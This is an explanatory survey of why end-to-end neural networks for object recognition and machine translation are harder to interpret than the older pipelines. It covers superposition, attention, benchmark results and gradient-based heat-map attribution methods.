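# Interpreting end-to-end neural networks for object recognition and machine translation

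## From pipelines of separate steps to single trained networks

Object recognition means naming what a photograph shows, and machine translation means turning a text in one language into a text in another. For decades both depended on pipelines, chains of separate steps that engineers designed or trained one at a time, each step passing a defined result to the next. During the 2010s researchers in both fields replaced the pipeline with an end-to-end network, a single neural network that they train as a whole on pairs of raw input and final output, without specifying any result in between. The new systems made far fewer mistakes, but researchers can't trace the remaining ones through a series of defined intermediate results. A branch of research now tries to explain what such networks do.

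A photograph of a bicycle leaning against a brick wall and the sentence "History is a great teacher" can illustrate the difference. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, pairs the sentence with the German "Die Geschichte ist ein großer Lehrer".

### The photograph and the sentence in the older pipelines

A recognition system from around 2008 began with a descriptor, a fixed procedure for turning pixels into numbers that change little when the lighting changes. In the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in 2005, the program compares the brightness on either side of every pixel, left against right and above against below. The two differences form an arrow called the gradient, whose length shows how sharply the brightness changes and whose angle shows the direction of the change. The program then divides the picture into cells of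 8 by 8 pixels, sorts the 64 arrows in each cell into nine ranges of angle, and adds up the lengths in each range, which gives nine numbers per cell. Finally, it rescales those numbers against the neighbouring cells, so that a shadow across part of the picture has little effect on them. David Lowe's slightly older scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) sums gradients in much the same way, but only around distinctive points such as corners.

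A person can view the result by drawing a few short strokes in each cell along its strongest edges. The bicycle then appears as two rough rings with diagonal bars between them.

Next came a parts model. The deformable parts model of Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues, a leading method from 2008 until the networks arrived, compares the HOG cells with one coarse template for the whole object and several finer templates for its parts. Nobody labels the parts by hand; training finds them, and for bicycles some of them tend to land on the wheels. Each part has a usual place, and the model charges a penalty for straying from it. The final score is

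score = (sum of template matches) − (sum of displacement penalties) + constant

Each template match is a weighted sum of HOG numbers, so once the parts are in place, the system is a linear classifier. It multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the results, and reports a bicycle if the total is above a threshold. With invented figures, the whole-object template might contribute 1.1, the two wheels 0.9 and 0.8, and the frame 0.3. Subtracting 0.4 for displacement and 2.0 for the constant leaves 0.7, which is above a threshold of zero. If the program had put the front wheel on a round road sign, an engineer could see the mistake by drawing the part's box on the photograph. Engineers may not have understood such a system completely, since a template holds hundreds of weights and few people ever read through them. But people had chosen what each step should do, so they could compare its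 output with that purpose.

Phrase-based translation, the main form of statistical machine translation in the 2000s, has the same character. Training starts with a large collection of sentences and their human translations, and first produces a word alignment, a list of which source words correspond to which words of the translation. The alignment program begins by treating every pairing of words within a sentence pair as equally likely. It counts how often each pair appears together across all the sentences, uses the counts to revise those likelihoods, and repeats. "Teacher" and "Lehrer" often appear together, while "teacher" and "ist" do so only by chance. For the example sentence, the alignment would link "history" with "Geschichte", "is" with "ist", "a" with "ein", "great" with "großer" and "teacher" with "Lehrer". "Die" has no match, because German uses an article there and English does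 not.

From the aligned sentences the system builds a phrase table. It collects pairs of word sequences whose alignment links all stay inside the pair, and gives each a probability by counting: if "great" occurs 1,000 times and 150 of those go with "großer", the entry reads 0.15. A language model, which engineers build from German text alone, supplies a separate count-based probability for each German word given the few words before it. Then a search program assembles the translation from left to right, phrase by phrase, keeping only the best partial translations as it goes. It ranks them by a weighted sum,

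score(y) = λ₁ log p(phrases) + λ₂ log p(language model) + λ₃ (reordering cost) + …

where tuning on held-out sentences sets the weights λ. Real systems had many more terms than this. Stahlberg mentions a very large number of highly engineered features.

A person can trace the system's choice of an adjective ending to a particular component. Suppose the phrase table prefers "große" (0.30) to "großer" (0.15) as a translation of "great" because "große" is more common, while the language model gives "ein großer Lehrer" a probability of 0.001 and the ungrammatical "ein große Lehrer" 0.00001. With both weights at 1, the correct version scores −8.8 and the wrong one −12.7. Anyone who wonders why the system wrote "großer" can print those four probabilities and see that the language model's outweighed the phrase table's. If the system had wrongly written "große", they could use the probabilities to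 find which component to repair.

### The same inputs in a single network

The turning point in object recognition came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet competition, a contest to assign photographs to 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among a system's five best guesses. Their entry had an error rate of 15.3% on the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which fed hand-designed descriptors to linear classifiers.

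The bicycle photograph, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, enters such a network as 150,528 numbers. A layer is one stage of arithmetic on them. In a convolutional layer a small filter, say 3 by 3 pixels, multiplies the 27 values beneath it by 27 weights and adds up the products. The layer keeps the sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero if not. The same filter slides over the whole picture and so yields a grid of numbers, and one layer has dozens or hundreds of filters. The next layer applies its own filters to those grids. From layer to layer the grids generally shrink, and each number comes to depend on a larger patch of the photograph. The last layer gives one score z for every label, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

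p(label i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The weights start out random. In training, a program feeds in a labelled photograph and computes the loss, −log p(correct label). If the network gives "bicycle" a probability of 0.20 the loss is 1.61, and at 0.25 it would be 1.39. Calculus then yields the gradient, which here means how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

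w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with η as the size of the step. The program repeats this over the whole training set, many times. ImageNet's training set had about 1.2 million photographs, and Krizhevsky's network had some 60 million weights.

The training procedure does not specify edges, wheels or frames. First-layer filters often come to respond to edges, much as HOG does, but they do so because it lowered the loss. Deeper layers have no design document to compare their weights with, which is a large part of why these networks are hard to interpret.

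In translation, neural networks at first took over single components of statistical systems, for instance by rescoring candidate translations, and left the rest of the machinery in place. Stahlberg dates the change to the systems of 2014 and 2015 that turned source sentence into target sentence with one large network. They are encoder-decoder models. An encoder reads the source sentence x, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and represents it as vectors, that is, lists of numbers. A decoder writes the translation y one token at a time, and each new token depends on the source and on the prefix, the part of the translation already written:

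p(y | x) = ∏_t p(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the prefix before it. The equation is the chain rule of probability and holds exactly. As Stahlberg notes, architectures differ in how they compute the factors. For the example sentence, a decoder might give "Die" a probability of 0.7, "Geschichte" 0.9, "ist" 0.95, "ein" 0.8, "großer" 0.6 and "Lehrer" 0.85, which multiply to 0.24 for the whole sentence. ("Großer" gets a lower probability because "guter" would also fit.) As with images, training adjusts all the weights together, here those of the encoder and decoder, to reduce the sum of −log p over the tokens of a human translation.

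Like the four numbers from the phrase-based system, that 0.6 reflects something about what "great" can mean and something about German endings. But it combines the two, and printing out the network's values does not separate them.

The earliest encoder-decoder models squeezed the source sentence into one vector of fixed length, however long the sentence was, and they translated long sentences badly. Attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, removed the bottleneck. The encoder keeps one vector per source token, and at each step the decoder computes a fresh weighted average of them. In the form that is now standard, each source token has a key vector k and a value vector v, the decoder's current state supplies a query vector q, and

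weight_i = softmax_i (q · k_i / √d)  and  output = Σ_i weight_i · v_i

where d is the length of the vectors. Stacking the queries, keys and values into matrices gives the usual compact version, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Suppose the decoder has written "Die Geschichte" and is about to produce the third word. Let the scores for "history", "is", "a", "great", "teacher" and the full stop be 1, 4, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.04, 0.87, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02, so the output vector is mostly the value vector of "is", and "ist" becomes the likely next word. Stahlberg shows real weights for this sentence, from a system with a slightly different scoring formula. There too, a high weight links "is" to "ist", although nobody had trained the system to align words. The resulting grid of weights closely resembles the old alignment table, but researchers have long disputed whether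 it explains the translation as the old table did.

### Transformers and general-purpose models

In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer, a translation model that relies almost entirely on attention. Its tokens also attend to other tokens in the same sentence (self-attention), so queries, keys and values can all come from that sentence. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned weights, and then passes every token through a small feedforward network. By the upper layers, the vector at the position of "is" contains information from across the sentence.

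Vision transformers apply the same architecture to pictures. They cut the photograph into squares, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, and treat each as a token, so the bicycle photograph becomes a sequence of 196 tokens. A convolutional filter combines only neighbouring pixels, so a convolutional network connects distant parts of the picture only in its deeper layers. In a vision transformer, the front wheel can influence the vector of the back wheel in the first layer. Since about 2021, the best published ImageNet scores have come mostly from vision transformers and transformer-convolution hybrids, usually trained on much larger image collections than ImageNet. General vision-language models now do much everyday recognition. They turn a photograph into tokens, process these together with a written question, and answer in text.

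Large language models changed translation more. Most have no separate encoder. The instruction, the English sentence and the German translation form one sequence, and the model predicts each token from everything before it. The factorisation above still holds, with x now the earlier part of the sequence. A 2015 network learned to translate only from translated sentences, whereas a language model first learns to continue all kinds of text.

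In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) write that the field has "almost fully transitioned" to such models. Their own system, from the company Cohere, has 218 billion weights and uses about 25 billion of them for any one token. After general pretraining, it went through five more rounds of training: two used example outputs, two used pairs of better and worse translations, and one used reinforcement learning with another language model as the judge. The judge was weak in some languages with little training data, and translation in a few of them got worse, so the team added the last round to repair the damage. The use of a judge makes the model's output harder to explain than that of older networks, because another network's judgments helped shape its weights.

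Results from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, show how far the transition has gone. Teams translate the same unseen texts, and annotators judge the translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, 36 from participants and 24 that the organisers collected from language models and online services. Most participants used large language models, usually fine-tuning one. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs. Human reference translations reached the winning group in only six of 15 pairs.

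WMT26 followed in Budapest in autumn 2026, and its programme, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, opens with the organisers' new findings paper. The human judgments are also public, and *In the Blind*, by one participating team (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), uses them to recompute scores for 44 systems. The resulting ranking is unofficial, and annotators did not score every system on the same texts, so the order is approximate. Human translation from scratch came first, though it was available for only six of the sixteen language pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the strongest entries.

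Automatic scores for newer models show the same pattern, but they call for some caution. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports scores out of 100 on the WMT26 texts of 89.5 for GPT-6.1-Sol, 89.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 66.5 for the commercial service Microsoft Translator. Two language models acted as judges, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also received the highest score as a translator. At WMT25, a system that led the automatic rankings in all but one language pair did considerably worse with human annotators. The task has also changed. Each text now comes with instructions, for example on formality or terminology, and ignoring them counts as an error (WMT, 2026). A service that accepts only the text to translate cannot follow them. This may partly explain why Google Translate trails Cohere's model by 15 points on the WMT26 texts but matches it on an older test set under a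 different metric.

Pipelines are coming back. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes an entry in which language models translate a text, translate it again to improve it, and then compare candidates in pairs to pick the best. Kanojia and colleagues built a similar pipeline, in which seven models produced candidate translations, three scoring networks rated them, a selection program kept one per document, and GPT-5.5 revised the weak ones. When the team ran a language identifier over the selected texts, it flagged 154 of 3,277 as being in the wrong language (nine of those were false alarms). Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Because the team had saved the output of every stage, they could trace the fault to the selection step and fix it there by penalizing candidates in the wrong language, as an engineer would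 have done in 2008. But the steps themselves are now end-to-end networks, and the saved outputs don't show what inside the scoring networks made them rate fluent Russian above correct Kazakh.

### Explanation, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a network's output is an account of why the network produced it from a given input. For example, an explanation could be a picture of a bicycle with the two wheels coloured red to show that those pixels raised the score for "bicycle". Most explanation methods that researchers have proposed are post-hoc, meaning they produce explanations after training, without changing the network.

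Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network computed. Suppose nearly every bicycle in the training photographs leaned against a brick wall, and the network's answer depends on the bricks. Covering the wall cuts the probability of "bicycle" from 0.9 to 0.3, while covering the bicycle hardly changes it. If an explanation uses red to mark the parts of the picture that influenced the answer, colouring the wall would be faithful, even if it looked odd, and colouring the wheels would not.

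Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A German teacher would accept the explanation that a network wrote "großer" because the coming noun, "Lehrer", is masculine, since that is the grammatical rule. The explanation may be correct, but it may also be that "großer" follows "ein" so often in the training text that the noun made no difference. The teacher's approval doesn't show which is true.

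This question hardly came up with the phrase-based system, because the search program added the same numbers that a person read in the phrase table. With an end-to-end network, somebody has to run an experiment to answer it, such as covering the wall.

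## Why the inside of an end-to-end network is hard to read

Covering the brick wall shows whether the answer "bicycle" depended on the bricks, but not how the network's millions of weights produced that answer from them. Anyone with a copy of the network can print all of those weights, along with every activation (the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces for a given input). Lillicrap and Kording (2019) begin *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* by noting that they have a complete description of a network, yet neither they nor anyone they know can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

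*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two senses in which a person can read a model. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The phrase-based translation system was only decomposable. Nobody could repeat its search by hand, but the entry giving "großer" a probability of 0.15 as a translation of "great" made sense by itself. A modern end-to-end network has neither property. Some of the reasons come from end-to-end training, some from neural networks in general, and some from the tasks, so going back to pipelines would remove only part of the difficulty.

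### Nobody defines the intermediate results

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes how, before about 2018, a language system might split a text into sentences, reduce words to their dictionary forms, label the parts of speech and parse the grammar before making any prediction. A linguist could mark each of those results right or wrong. End-to-end training only compares the final output with the correct one. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) note that one could, at least in theory, look up the importance of features such as word classes in the older systems, whereas the networks learn from pairs of inputs and outputs with no linguistic features specified. In *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) also say that end-to-end learning makes the inside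 of image networks a black box.

The intermediate numbers in a network have no labels, and the training objective doesn't determine what they should be. Suppose one layer passes two numbers to the next, a for wheels and b for bricks, and the next layer computes 3a + b. Another network could pass the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b, and compute 2s + d. The two networks give the same output for every picture, so they have the same loss, but a person could name the intermediate numbers only in the first.

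*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) states this more generally: if a layer's vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix M and the weights that follow by the inverse of M, the network computes the same function in different coordinates. There is less freedom to change coordinates where a layer treats each number separately, for example by replacing negative values with zero. This somewhat encourages features to line up with single units (individual neurons or channels). It applies to the filters of a convolutional network, but not to the vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer.

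This source of opacity does come from end-to-end training. In a pipeline, the engineers of one step can't replace "wheel" and "brick" with a sum and a difference, because the next step is built to take the original two. End-to-end training leaves the network free to make such changes. Leech and colleagues explain that adjusting all the layers jointly produces better internal representations, and so better results when there is enough data, but that losing separate modules makes the system's decisions harder to interpret. Designs that restore named steps give up some of that freedom.

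Two training runs may also settle on different solutions. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) cites networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Researchers trained them on the same data from different random starting weights, and pictures meant to show what each network relied on differed between runs. The differences may come partly from how the pictures are made, but there may also be no single correct account of how a network detects Alzheimer's.

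### Features that share units

Even in layers where single units could have clear meanings, many do not. Zhang and Zhu describe filters that respond to both the head and the tail of an animal. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The leading explanation for such units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space.

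Take three features, "wheel", "brick" and "fur", and a layer with two units. Draw the two units as the axes of a plane and give each feature an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

wheel = (1, 0), brick = (−0.5, 0.87), fur = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores a picture by adding the arrows of the features present. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored point with that feature's arrow. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2. A picture containing only a wheel therefore gives readings of 1 for wheel, −1/2 for brick and −1/2 for fur. The next layer sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, so two units have stored three features without error.

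The bicycle against the wall causes trouble, because it contains both a wheel and bricks. The stored point is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. If a dog joins the picture, the three arrows cancel and the layer stores (0, 0), the same as for an empty picture. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the general reading for feature i as

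reading_i = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j

where x_i is the strength of the feature and w_i is its arrow. The sum is the interference from all the other features present.

Whether it is better for features to share units depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose that wheel, brick and fur are each present in 5% of pictures, independently of one another. Two or more then occur together in only 0.7% of pictures, and sharing gives an average squared error, summed over the features, of about 0.004. Giving wheel and brick a unit each and always guessing the average for fur would give an error of about 0.05. If each feature were present in half of all pictures, the error would be 0.56 with sharing and only 0.25 without a unit for fur.

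Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks that they trained on artificial data. The networks had to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers and recover it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where the columns of W are the arrows, b is a constant for each feature, and ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on common features stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Three equally important and equally rare features form the triangle above, and each gets two thirds of a dimension. Without the ReLU, superposition never paid off.

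The first of the two units has an activation of 1 for wheel and −0.5 for both brick and fur, so a researcher who sees −0.5 can't tell which of those two is present. The second is positive for brick and negative for fur. The layer holds the information only in the combination of its units. Larger layers can combine far more features this way, because the number of almost perpendicular arrows can grow exponentially with the number of units. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together tended to get opposite arrows, while features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular ones. If real networks do the same, a polysemantic unit may respond to seemingly unrelated things because they seldom appear in the same picture.

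Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition is probably not the whole explanation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats it as a possible cause of some polysemantic units, and questions whether every feature is a single direction. Lecomte and colleagues show mathematically that random starting weights can produce polysemantic units even when units outnumber features, a result summarised in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024).

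Superposition is a general feature of neural networks, and could also occur in one that served as a single step of a pipeline with a carefully defined output. Researchers have tried to prevent it with a different activation function, which gave more units a single meaning but made others less interpretable, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). Another approach leaves the network unchanged and tries to recover the arrows with an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder.

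### Effects that depend on the rest of the input

In a linear model, raising a feature by one always changes the score by that feature's weight, whatever else is in the picture. In a network, the effect can depend on the other features. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(front wheel + back wheel − 1), with each wheel counting as 1 if present and 0 if not. One wheel alone gives 0 and both together give 1. Removing either wheel from the complete bicycle lowers the result by 1, so each seems to contribute the full 1, although the two contributions should total only 1. In a picture with no back wheel, the front wheel has no effect.

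In attention, even the weights depend on the input. When the decoder was about to write "ist", the source word "is" had a weight of 0.87 and "history" had a weight of 0.04. If "is" were deleted from the source and the other scores stayed the same, the weight of "history" would rise to 0.32, because the softmax would divide the total weight among the remaining words.

Lipton warns that an explanation of which pixels mattered in a picture holds only for that picture, and may look very different after a single pixel changes. Zhao similarly warns that intervening on one feature in a transformer can change attention patterns and other calculations downstream, so estimates based on tiny changes fail for larger ones.

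This too applies to neural networks in general, and to other nonlinear models. Engineers can't leave the nonlinearity out, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. The older pipelines were also partly nonlinear. The deformable parts model searched for the best place to put each wheel, so a wheel-like road sign could change the contribution of the real wheel. But this happened in a step with a known purpose, and an engineer could check its result.

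### Size

Krizhevsky's 2012 network had about 60 million weights. The larger version of the 2017 transformer had 213 million, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion, and Cohere's 2026 translation model has 218 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a 2025 general language model with downloadable weights, has about a trillion. Many companies don't publish the number of weights in their strongest models.

These networks also perform too many calculations for a person to follow. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier with about 50 million parameters, which performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture. At one operation per second, a person would need more than 300 years. Gilpin and colleagues point out that a list of all these operations would be a complete explanation. It would also be useless to a reader, and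 they see this conflict between completeness and intelligibility as the field's central challenge.

Size rules out simulatability, but it can't be the main reason the parts lack meaning. People could read any single entry in a phrase table with many millions of entries, while the layer in the bricks-and-fur example has only two units and neither has a natural name. Networks are large partly because the task requires storing a lot, as when a system recognises 1,000 kinds of object, and partly because they tend to work better with more weights than the finished solution needs. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers have compressed ImageNet classifiers a great deal, though not readily below about 100,000 parameters.

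### Tasks that may have no short rule

Even 100,000 parameters are far too many to read, and Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the world the network has to describe. They compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go. Players have long written instructional books about it, but however many rules a player learns, the ones they haven't learned still matter.

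They argue that object recognition is like Go. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from a general principle, so a person has to learn each one separately, and the same is true for thousands of other kinds of object. Shorter descriptions leave out some of these facts, so they tend to perform worse.

The instructions for training are short by comparison. Lillicrap and Kording put them at under 100 lines of code. Leech and colleagues cite Arora and Zhang's calculation that 1,032 bits, about 129 characters of text, can specify the training of a 95% accurate ImageNet model if the best practices of 2011 are taken as known. Nearly everything else in the finished network comes from the training images. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people understand such networks best through their architecture, objective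 and learning rule. Lipton is less confident of even this understanding, because the methods that train deep networks lack the guarantees available for linear models.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument doesn't quite establish that networks are unreadable. It rules out a short account of the whole network much more convincingly than it rules out a good account of one decision. The figure of 100,000 is what compression methods had achieved by 2019, not a proven minimum, and the paper notes a possible exception. A long description can also be readable. A German dictionary has no short summary, but anyone can look up "Lehrer" in it. Similarly, to explain the network's decision about one photograph, a person needs only the part of the network's knowledge that affected that decision. Lillicrap and Kording want a language in which people could write a good recogniser directly as code. That is a demanding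 standard, though they allow that someone may one day meet it.

If they are right, this difficulty comes from the task and would remain under any method. The deformable parts model had no short rule for cats either, and it recognised them less well. Similarly, people may say that they recognised a cat by its ears and whiskers, yet they would also recognise it from behind. Lipton notes that people may decide by one process and explain by another, and that humans have none of the transparency that others demand of models. Translation is a mixed case, because the endings of German adjectives fit into a small table, but the contexts in which "great" becomes "großer", "guter" or "toller" do not.

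### Rules or stored examples

Elton extends this argument, claiming that a few simple rules that reproduced most of a network's answers would still misdescribe how the network reaches those answers, because networks interpolate between their training examples.

The evidence is double descent. As researchers enlarge a network, its error on new examples first falls, then rises as the network starts to fit accidents of the training data, then falls again past the size at which the network can fit every training example exactly. Elton places modern networks in this last region and concludes, following Hasson and colleagues, that they fit a smooth, flexible curve through the examples. If the examples are noisy points along the parabola y = x², such a network predicts well between neighbouring points, but nothing in it corresponds to squaring, and its predictions fail beyond the last point.

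Elton's own example is a network trained to outline the L1 vertebra in CT scans. Radiologists look for the lowest vertebra with ribs and take the one below it. The network was brittle, so Elton suspected that it did something else, such as finding the bright object just above the kidneys. Since that is also a simple rule, the example is a good warning against assuming that a network follows the human rule, but weaker evidence that it follows no simple rule.

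Double descent is also weak support for the conclusion. Elton says it seems to be universal in machine learning, and it does occur in linear regression, where a person can look up the one weight for each input. So its presence can't show that a model has no readable structure. Some networks also do learn a rule. Zhao describes experiments on addition modulo a prime p, in which totals wrap round to zero on reaching p, as on a clock. Researchers train a network on some of the p² possible sums and test it on the rest. It soon gets all the training sums right and almost none of the others, as a lookup table would. Much later in training, it gets the others right as well. Researchers have found that such networks represent the numbers as waves, which suit arithmetic on a circle.

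Elton could still be right about most of what image networks do, because recognising balloons may not have a short rule as modular addition does. Interpolation also requires some measure of how close examples are to each other. Elton thinks networks interpolate over a very large number of features, some of them specific to the training data. If so, a researcher still needs to find out what those features are, and a short list of familiar ones, such as a cat's whiskers, would leave most of them out.

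### A translation is a chain of decisions

An image classifier makes one decision per picture, but a translation model makes one for every token it produces. "History is a great teacher." has six tokens, including the full stop, and its German translation has seven. Each of the seven depends on all six source tokens, which makes 42 possible influences, and on the tokens before it in the translation, which adds another 21. A complete account of which token affected which would need 63 numbers for this short sentence, even without describing the layers in between.

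The model's word choices also depend on one another. One explanation for "großer" is that the model had already written "ein", after which "große" would be wrong. But "ein" fits only if a masculine or neuter noun is coming, and the model had not yet written "Lehrer". If the teacher were a woman, it could have written "eine große Lehrerin". Either something inside the network already favoured "Lehrer" when the model wrote "ein", or "ein" was the more common article and the noun followed from it. The finished sentence would be the same either way. If "ein" and "eine" have nearly equal probabilities, a slight difference in the source may also change which one the model writes and alter every word after it.

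Each translated word depends on the earlier ones because the words must fit together and the system produces them from left to right. End-to-end training didn't introduce this dependence. The phrase-based system also chose German words partly based on what it had already written, but its language model used only the last few words and produced a separate probability. In a neural translation model, all the preceding output can affect the next token, and its influence is mixed with that of the source sentence in the same activations.

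### Were the older systems easier to read?

So far the comparison has favoured the pipelines, perhaps too much. Lipton disputes the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model with enough inputs is no longer simulatable, and one with heavily engineered inputs is no longer decomposable, because a weight explains little when its input is hard to understand. Lipton argues that linear models often need such inputs to compete with networks, which can start from pixels or words that anyone understands. Weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, since old people are both more often vaccinated and more at risk.

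Researchers still commonly count linear models as decomposable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does so because the size and sign of each weight directly indicate a feature's contribution. This fairly describes what the model computes, even in the flu example, where the weight is accurate and only the conclusion about vaccines is wrong. But knowing the weight doesn't help someone who can't tell what the feature is.

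In a footnote to their comparison, Belinkov and Glass also question how feasible it would be to interpret a support vector machine with very many dimensions. This classifier compares a new input with selected training examples, called support vectors, and adds up the weighted similarities. In a linear support vector machine, the sum reduces to one weight per feature. In other kinds it does not, and a reader has to interpret a long list of examples, each with thousands of numbers. Older language systems often used such classifiers, and although their features had readable names, the way the classifier combined them might not have been readable.

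The best evidence on this question comes from object recognition. The deformable parts model once detected a car, with high confidence, in a patch of open water. The HOG numbers were too many to inspect directly, so to find out why, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, built a program called HOGgles that turns them back into a picture. From about a million image patches, it learned about 1,000 pairs, each with a small piece of picture and the matching piece of HOG. To visualise a new set of HOG numbers, the program finds a few HOG pieces that add up to them in certain proportions, then adds up the matching pieces of picture in the same proportions. The patch of water came out looking like a car, and other confident mistakes also looked like the objects the detector had reported.

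The team then tested how well people could read HOG. They showed online workers visualisations of 2,000 image patches and asked which of 20 kinds of object each contained. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. With the usual drawing of short strokes, the workers were right 19% of the time and computer vision PhD students 23%. With the new pictures, the workers were right 38% of the time. The strokes worked better only for bicycles (41% against 31%), probably because wheels leave distinctive circles. The two rough rings in the bicycle example therefore make HOG look more readable than it usually was.

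People had designed every step of HOG, yet experts still couldn't read its output. Knowing how each number is computed is evidently not enough to understand what thousands of them mean together. The new pictures also need some caution, because many images share the same HOG numbers, and a program that builds its answer from pieces of natural photographs will tend to produce a natural-looking one. A longer version of the work, *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), addresses the first problem by recovering several different images for each set of numbers.

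Because the detector was a pipeline, Vondrick and colleagues could ask whether the features, the learning algorithm or the training data had caused the false car. They concluded that the features had, and that a better algorithm or more data would be unlikely to help, because HOG had already discarded much of what distinguishes water from a car. Researchers can turn the activations of a layer in an end-to-end network back into pictures in the same way, as the 2015 version of the study does. But blaming an error on one layer rather than another is much harder, because the layers were trained together and nobody specified what each should do.

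## How heat maps explain an image classifier's decision

Researchers can investigate which parts of a photograph a network's output depended on, even when nobody can explain what each layer does. An attribution assigns each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Drawing these scores over the photograph as colours produces a heat map.

The methods below take a trained network, one photograph x and one label, and return a number for every pixel or region. They use different definitions of contribution, so their results can differ for the same photograph. In the formulas, f(x) is the network's output for the chosen label. Methods that use gradients usually take the score before the softmax, because the probability of "bicycle" can also rise when the score of another label falls.

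### The plain gradient

In training, a program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same calculation to the pixels. The weights stay fixed, and one backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the score with respect to each colour value of each pixel. The map keeps the largest of the three absolute values:

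M_i = max over colours |∂f/∂x_i,colour|

A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. For images close to the photograph, the network behaves roughly like a linear model with the gradient as its weights, and the map shows the size of those weights. Because the map uses absolute values, readers can't tell evidence for a bicycle from evidence against one.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, point out a more basic problem. If the classifier really is linear, its gradient is the same for every photograph, so a bicycle and an empty room get the same map. The usual remedy is gradient × input,

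R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

which for a linear model is the weight times the value, as in the sums of the deformable parts model.

Gradients of deep networks are also noisy. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, fed a classifier successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient for "barbell" jumped about much faster than the score itself. A method called SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over N copies of the photograph, each with different random noise ε added:

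(1/N) Σ_n ∇f(x + ε_n)

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Averaging over nearby pictures doesn't help when the score is flat across the whole neighbourhood. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The input x can represent the number of wheels in view. The output f is 0 with no wheels, rises to 1 as the first wheel appears, and stays at 1 when a second is added. At x = 2, the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so f = 1. The wheels account for this entire output, but the slope there is 0, so the gradient and gradient × input both assign them a score of 0.

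Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of anything to recognise. It collects the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

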